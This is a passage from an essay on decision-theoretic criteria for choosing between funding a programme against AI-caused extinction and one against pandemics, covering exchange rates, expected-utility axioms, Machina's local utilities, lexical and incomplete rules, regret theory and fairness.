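A procedure is better suited to settling what a criterion leaves open, such as how much weight to give future generations, how much disproportion counts as gross, or which programmes to compare. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for climate change, in which assessments of catastrophic risk are "fed into" democratic deliberation. For programmes A and B, an assembly might decide that each future generation should be given some weight, while specialists estimate how much each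 programme would reduce the risks. The public would still need to see how the assembly's decision and the specialists' estimates are combined to rank the programmes.

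## Can a criterion avoid both expected value and probability alone?

Several of the rules discussed so far avoid both, including risk weighting and expected utility when the utilities are not proportional to lives saved. But real programmes usually change the probabilities only slightly, and for small changes most of these rules reduce to a single number: how much protection against G the funder will give up for a little more protection against X. A rule can avoid setting such a number in only a few ways, and each has a drawback.

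### The exchange rate between G and X

This number, the criterion's exchange rate, is how many percentage points off the chance of G are worth as much as one point off the chance of X. In the running example, programme A reduces the chance of X by 0.08 points more than programme B does, and B reduces the chance of G by 1 point more than A does. Since 1/0.08 is 12.5, the funder should choose A if her exchange rate is above 12.5 and B if it is below.

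| Criterion | Exchange rate | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total probability of catastrophe | 1 | B |
| Fewest expected deaths among people now alive | 10 | B |
| *Ex ante* contractualism, if G is equally likely to kill anyone | 10 | B |
| Expected value | x | A if x is above 12.5 |
| Expected utility, with badness proportional to deaths to the power 1.1 | 12.6 | A |
| Risk weighting with p², if x is 10 | 12.4, but varies with the starting probabilities | B |
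| Lexical rule that puts X first | Infinite | A |
| Maximin | None | Neither |

A triangle can show the same comparison. The distance along its bottom edge is the chance of G, and the height above that edge is the chance of X. Each option is a point in the triangle, and the bottom left corner is where neither catastrophe can happen. Machina (1990) uses a similar diagram, with slightly different axes, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*.

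Under expected value, equally good options lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, falling one unit for every x units across. These lines are parallel, and lower ones are better. If all catastrophes count alike, the lines fall at 45 degrees, and they become flatter as X gets worse relative to G. Programme A's point is 1 unit to the right of B's and 0.08 units below it, so A is better if the lines are flatter than the one joining the two points. Risk weighting bends the lines, so their slope depends on the world's current position in the triangle. A lexical rule has no such lines, because no two points are equally good.

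### Why four axioms lead to one exchange rate

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks options by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four, for options with known probabilities:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
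2. **Transitivity.** If L₁ is at least as good as L₂, and L₂ at least as good as L₃, then L₁ is at least as good as L₃.
3. **Continuity.** If L₁ is at least as good as L₂, and L₂ at least as good as L₃, then some gamble between L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good as L₂.
4. **Independence.** L₁ is at least as good as L₂ if and only if a gamble that gives L₁ with probability p, and otherwise L₃, is at least as good as one that gives L₂ with probability p, and otherwise L₃. This holds for every L₃ and every p above zero.

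The proof is short when the only outcomes are X, G and no catastrophe, in that order from worst to best.

1. By continuity, there is some probability q such that the funder finds a certain G exactly as bad as a chance q of X with no catastrophe otherwise.
2. By independence, she can replace G with that gamble wherever it occurs. An option with a chance p(X) of X and p(G) of G is therefore exactly as good as one with a chance p(X) + q·p(G) of X and no chance of G.
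3. By independence again, a lower chance of X is better when the only alternative is no catastrophe. She must therefore prefer whichever option has the lower p(X) + q·p(G). Completeness and transitivity ensure that this ranks every option consistently.

Her exchange rate is 1/q everywhere in the triangle. Programme A is better if q is below 8%. So we can ask her whether she would rather have a pandemic that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity or an 8% chance that everyone dies. If she chooses the pandemic, she should fund A. Someone who counts only expected deaths among people now alive would choose the 8% chance, because it means 640 million expected deaths instead of 800 million.

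One such question may not be enough to find her rate. *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* (Machina, 1985) reports experiments that inferred people's utilities from their answers about gambles. The inferred utilities tended to be higher when the probability of winning was higher, although they should not depend on the probabilities in the questions. The funder might likewise reveal one rate when asked about an 8% chance of extinction and another when asked about 0.08%.

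The rules that differ from expected utility break at least one of the axioms:

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical rule | Continuity | No cut in the chance of G makes up for any rise in the chance of X |
| Limit on the acceptable chance of X | Continuity and independence | A tiny change can move an option from acceptable to unacceptable |
| Risk weighting | Independence | The choice can depend on a danger that neither programme affects |
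| Maximality with a range of probabilities | Completeness | Some pairs of programmes have no ranking |
| Ignoring small differences in the chance of X | Transitivity | There may be no best option |

Independence is the most disputed of the four. Suppose the chance of G rises by 10 points whichever programme the funder chooses. The programmes still differ by 0.08 points of X and 1 point of G, so by independence her choice should stay the same. But if she weights risk with p² and x is 10, her exchange rate rises from 12.4 to about 14, and she switches from B to A.

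The usual defence of independence uses a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the funder gets the same thing whatever she chose, so her choice matters only if it lands heads. She should therefore choose as if she knew it had landed heads.

Many people choose differently. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, which breaks the axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, made the same choices, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. But Machina cites three experiments in which people read arguments for both sides,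 and none found a general shift towards the choices that fit expected utility.

This is evidence about how people choose, and they may choose wrongly. People who reject independence may also make a plan and then want to abandon it once part of the uncertainty is resolved, and some of their rules can lead them to refuse free information.

### Representation is not justification

The theorem produces utilities that represent a person's preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences are good. Suppose a funder has an exchange rate of 1,000 because a film about robots frightened her, and she applies it consistently to every choice. The theorem represents her as maximising expected utility, with X a thousand times as bad as G. It does the same for someone who puts pandemics first at an exchange rate of 3.

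Philosophers disagree about what the utilities are. Some think they measure something real, such as how good an outcome is or how strongly a person desires it. Others think they are only a convenient summary of the person's preferences. On the second view, the funder's argument would be circular if she defended preferring programme A by saying that it has more expected utility, since it has more only because she prefers it. If the axioms are sound, they justify having one exchange rate, but she needs a further argument for a rate above 12.5.

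Expected utility originated as an alternative to expected value. In the eighteenth century, Nicholas Bernoulli described a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Machina calculates that for someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the game is worth about $9.

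Since utilities need not be proportional to lives either, expected utility is itself a criterion that is neither expected value nor probability alone.

Expected utility still limits what a funder can choose. Machina considers replacing one large nuclear plant with two smaller ones in different places, which roughly doubles the chance of an accident but makes an accident less harmful. If the chance of an accident doubles, the reduction in that chance needed to offset a slightly larger loss must also double, whatever utilities a society gives to losses of different sizes.

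Even this limit no longer applies if the funder can describe outcomes however she likes. Some defenders of expected utility explain Allais's result by saying that winning nothing is worse for someone who has turned down a certain million, because she will regret it. "Nothing" and "nothing, with regret" then count as different outcomes, and the choices no longer violate the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that this makes the theory trivial, since finer descriptions could make almost any set of choices fit it.

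Someone could treat extinction caused by AI and extinction caused by a pandemic as different outcomes with different utilities. With x at 10, she would put programme A first if she counted extinction caused by AI as even slightly more than 1.2 times as bad. Her preferences satisfy every axiom, but her criterion names AI, so it fails the first of the four tests for a criterion. Besides the axioms, she needs a rule that outcomes may have different utilities only if they differ in some feature that matters and that any risk might have.

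### Small changes and local utilities

Dropping the independence axiom affects the choice between two small programmes less than one might expect. In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, Machina (1982) showed that the main tools of expected utility theory still work without the axiom if preferences are smooth. Roughly, this means that the value of an option has no jumps or sharp corners as the probabilities change.

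Let V(P) be the value that the criterion gives to a set of probabilities P, and let P₀ be the baseline. For a small change from P₀ to P,

V(P) − V(P₀) ≈ U₁·(change in p₁) + U₂·(change in p₂) + … + Uₙ·(change in pₙ),

where Uᵢ is the rate at which V rises with the probability of outcome i, measured at P₀. The right-hand side is simply the change in expected utility if outcome i has utility Uᵢ. Machina calls these numbers the local utilities at P₀. The reasoning is the same as for any smooth curve, which looks almost straight when we examine a short enough piece of it.

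For the funder who weights risk with p² and has an x of 10, the local utilities at the baseline are 0 for no catastrophe, −1 for G and −12.4 for X. When she compares small programmes, she chooses like someone who maximises expected utility and considers X 12.4 times as bad as G. For A and B, this approximation predicts that she will switch to programme A when x is above 10.07, which is close to the exact threshold of 10.13.

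The local approximation gets worse as programmes get larger. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, points out that local utilities change when risk changes a lot. For this funder, a one-point cut in the chance of G trades against a cut in the chance of X at a rate of 12.3. The rate is 11.7 for a ten-point cut in the chance of G, and 11.1 for a programme that removes all 20 points. That difference could decide a close choice between plans for a whole government's budget, but it hardly affects a choice between programmes that each change a probability by a point or less.

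Machina also shows how to reach exact conclusions about large changes by adding up small changes along a straight line between two options. If the funder's exchange rate is above 12.5 at every point on the line between A and B, she must prefer A, whatever her preferences are elsewhere. Her rule also respects stochastic dominance if, throughout the triangle, her local utility is highest for no catastrophe and lowest for X, which keeps her exchange rate above 1. So someone can reject independence without having to choose options that are plainly worse.

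Catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny, differ in more than the number of deaths they cause. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends some of Machina's results to outcomes with several dimensions, including under a version of risk weighting.

Smooth alternatives therefore differ from expected utility mainly in the exchange rate they set and in letting that rate change with circumstances. If the chance that AI causes X were the worried forecasters' 20% instead of 5%, the p² funder's rate would rise from 12.4 to about 13, and she would choose programme A. With the sceptics' 0.12%, her rate would fall to about 12.3. The baseline danger from AI can thus affect her choice even when the programmes' effects stay the same, but only when the choice is already close.

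Smooth rules differ on which way the exchange rate should move. Under p², it rises as G becomes more likely. Machina's hypothesis, which he based on choices like those in Allais's problem, is that people become more cautious as their overall prospects improve. The exchange rate would then rise as G becomes *less* likely, so progress against pandemics would strengthen the case for prioritizing AI risk.

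### Rules that jump

A criterion can avoid setting an ordinary exchange rate by allowing jumps in its ranking. A lexical rule does this by making the rate infinite. Like maxipok, it favours programme A without any specific reference to AI.

But the funder gains nothing from the jump in this case, since any rate above 12.5 leads to the same choice. At a rate of one million, she would give up a one-point cut in the chance of G for a cut of one in 100 million in the chance of X. The lexical rule would lead to a different choice only if the cut in the chance of X were even smaller, and the rule is hardest to defend in those cases.

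The lexical rule also fails to avoid both expected value and probability alone. It ranks options only by their probability of X, unless those probabilities are equal. Some philosophers instead allow infinite utilities, using number systems that can compare infinite quantities. If X is infinitely worse than G, the lexical rule becomes a form of expected utility.

A limit on acceptable risk puts the jump at the limit instead. The funder can use an ordinary exchange rate on either side of the limit and an infinite one for any step across it. As before, this helps programme A only if the limit happens to fall between the two programmes' chances of X. The least arbitrary limit is zero, but neither programme's chance of X is close to zero.

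### Rules that leave some pairs unranked

The funder might instead deny that she has a single exchange rate. She may find G and X so different that no number seems right, just as someone may be unable to rank a career as a priest against one in the army. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that expected utility theory doesn't require completeness, the assumption that a person can compare every pair of options. If the preferences the funder does have are orderly enough, there are utility functions that fit all of them, though these functions may differ in how they order the pairs she can't rank.

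In the running example, this gives her a range of exchange rates. If the range runs from 15 to 10,000, she should choose programme A, because A is better at every rate. If it runs from 5 to 50, neither programme is better at every rate, so she may prioritise either AI or pandemics. This approach therefore favours AI only if her lowest rate is above 12.5, and a critic who gives little weight to future generations would reject such a range.

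Treating her doubt about the rate like any other uncertainty and averaging over it doesn't give her a definite answer, because the result depends on which catastrophe she uses as the unit, and the example gives her no reason to prefer either. Suppose she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5 or 50. If she sets the badness of G at 1, the average badness of X is 27.5, so she should choose programme A. If she sets the badness of X at 1, the badness of G is either 0.2 or 0.02, and the average is 0.11. X is then about 9 times as bad as G, so she should choose programme B.

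An incomplete rule may give no guidance where the funder most wants it. Machina regards giving up completeness or transitivity as a much deeper break with the traditional theory of choice than giving up independence, which only changes the formula for V.

### Rules that use more than the probabilities of outcomes

Every rule that represents each option as a point in the triangle assumes that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this the reduction principle, and suggests that the old dispute between Allais and Savage over independence might be better seen as a dispute over this principle and transitivity.

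Regret theory, one alternative, scores each result by comparing it with what the other option would have produced in the same circumstances, and it can give large differences disproportionate weight. Suppose the funder squares each difference. Programme A, which has a 0.1% chance of preventing X, then scores 0.001x², while Programme B scores 0.01 + 0.0002x². A is therefore better if x is above about 3.5, and AI comes first even if only present lives count.

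The rule doesn't name AI, and it gives a reason that many people would recognise, namely that failing to stop the end of humanity would be far more regrettable than failing to stop a lesser disaster. Its cost becomes clear when there are more than two options. Suppose three plans save different numbers of people (in millions) in three equally likely situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
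|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan Q | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan R | 2 | 0 | 1 |

P saves 2 million more people than Q in situation 3 and 1 million fewer in each of the other two. Squaring these differences gives 4 in favour of P and 1 + 1 = 2 in favour of Q, so P beats Q. Likewise, Q beats R and R beats P. The funder's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though all three plans have the same odds: a one-third chance each of saving nobody, 1 million people and 2 million people.

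Comparing outcomes with what would otherwise have happened doesn't always strengthen the case for prioritizing AI risk. The funder who was averse to making no difference also made this comparison, and her break-even ratio rose to 108.

A criterion could also take fairness into account. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug. Tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, although exactly one will live either way. Richard Bradley and Stefánsson have proposed keeping expected utility for such cases and letting the value of an outcome depend on what might have happened instead. Dying after losing a fair toss can then be less bad than dying without having had a chance. Their proposal gives extra weight to programme B if G would kill only people who have no access to vaccines, but none to A, because X kills everyone.

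A funder could also give more weight to dangers that some people impose on others without their consent. This is a feature that any risk might have, and it applies to reckless AI development as well as to careless experiments on pathogens. Suppose that x is 10 and that all the danger from AI is of this kind:

| Share of the harm prevented by B that people would have imposed | A is better if imposed harm counts more than |
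|---|---|
| None | 1.2 times as much as other harm |
| Half | 1.5 times as much |
| Five-sixths or more | Never |

Putting AI first on these grounds requires evidence about where pandemics come from as well as about AI. It also requires explaining to somebody likely to die in a natural pandemic why her death should count for less because nobody caused it.
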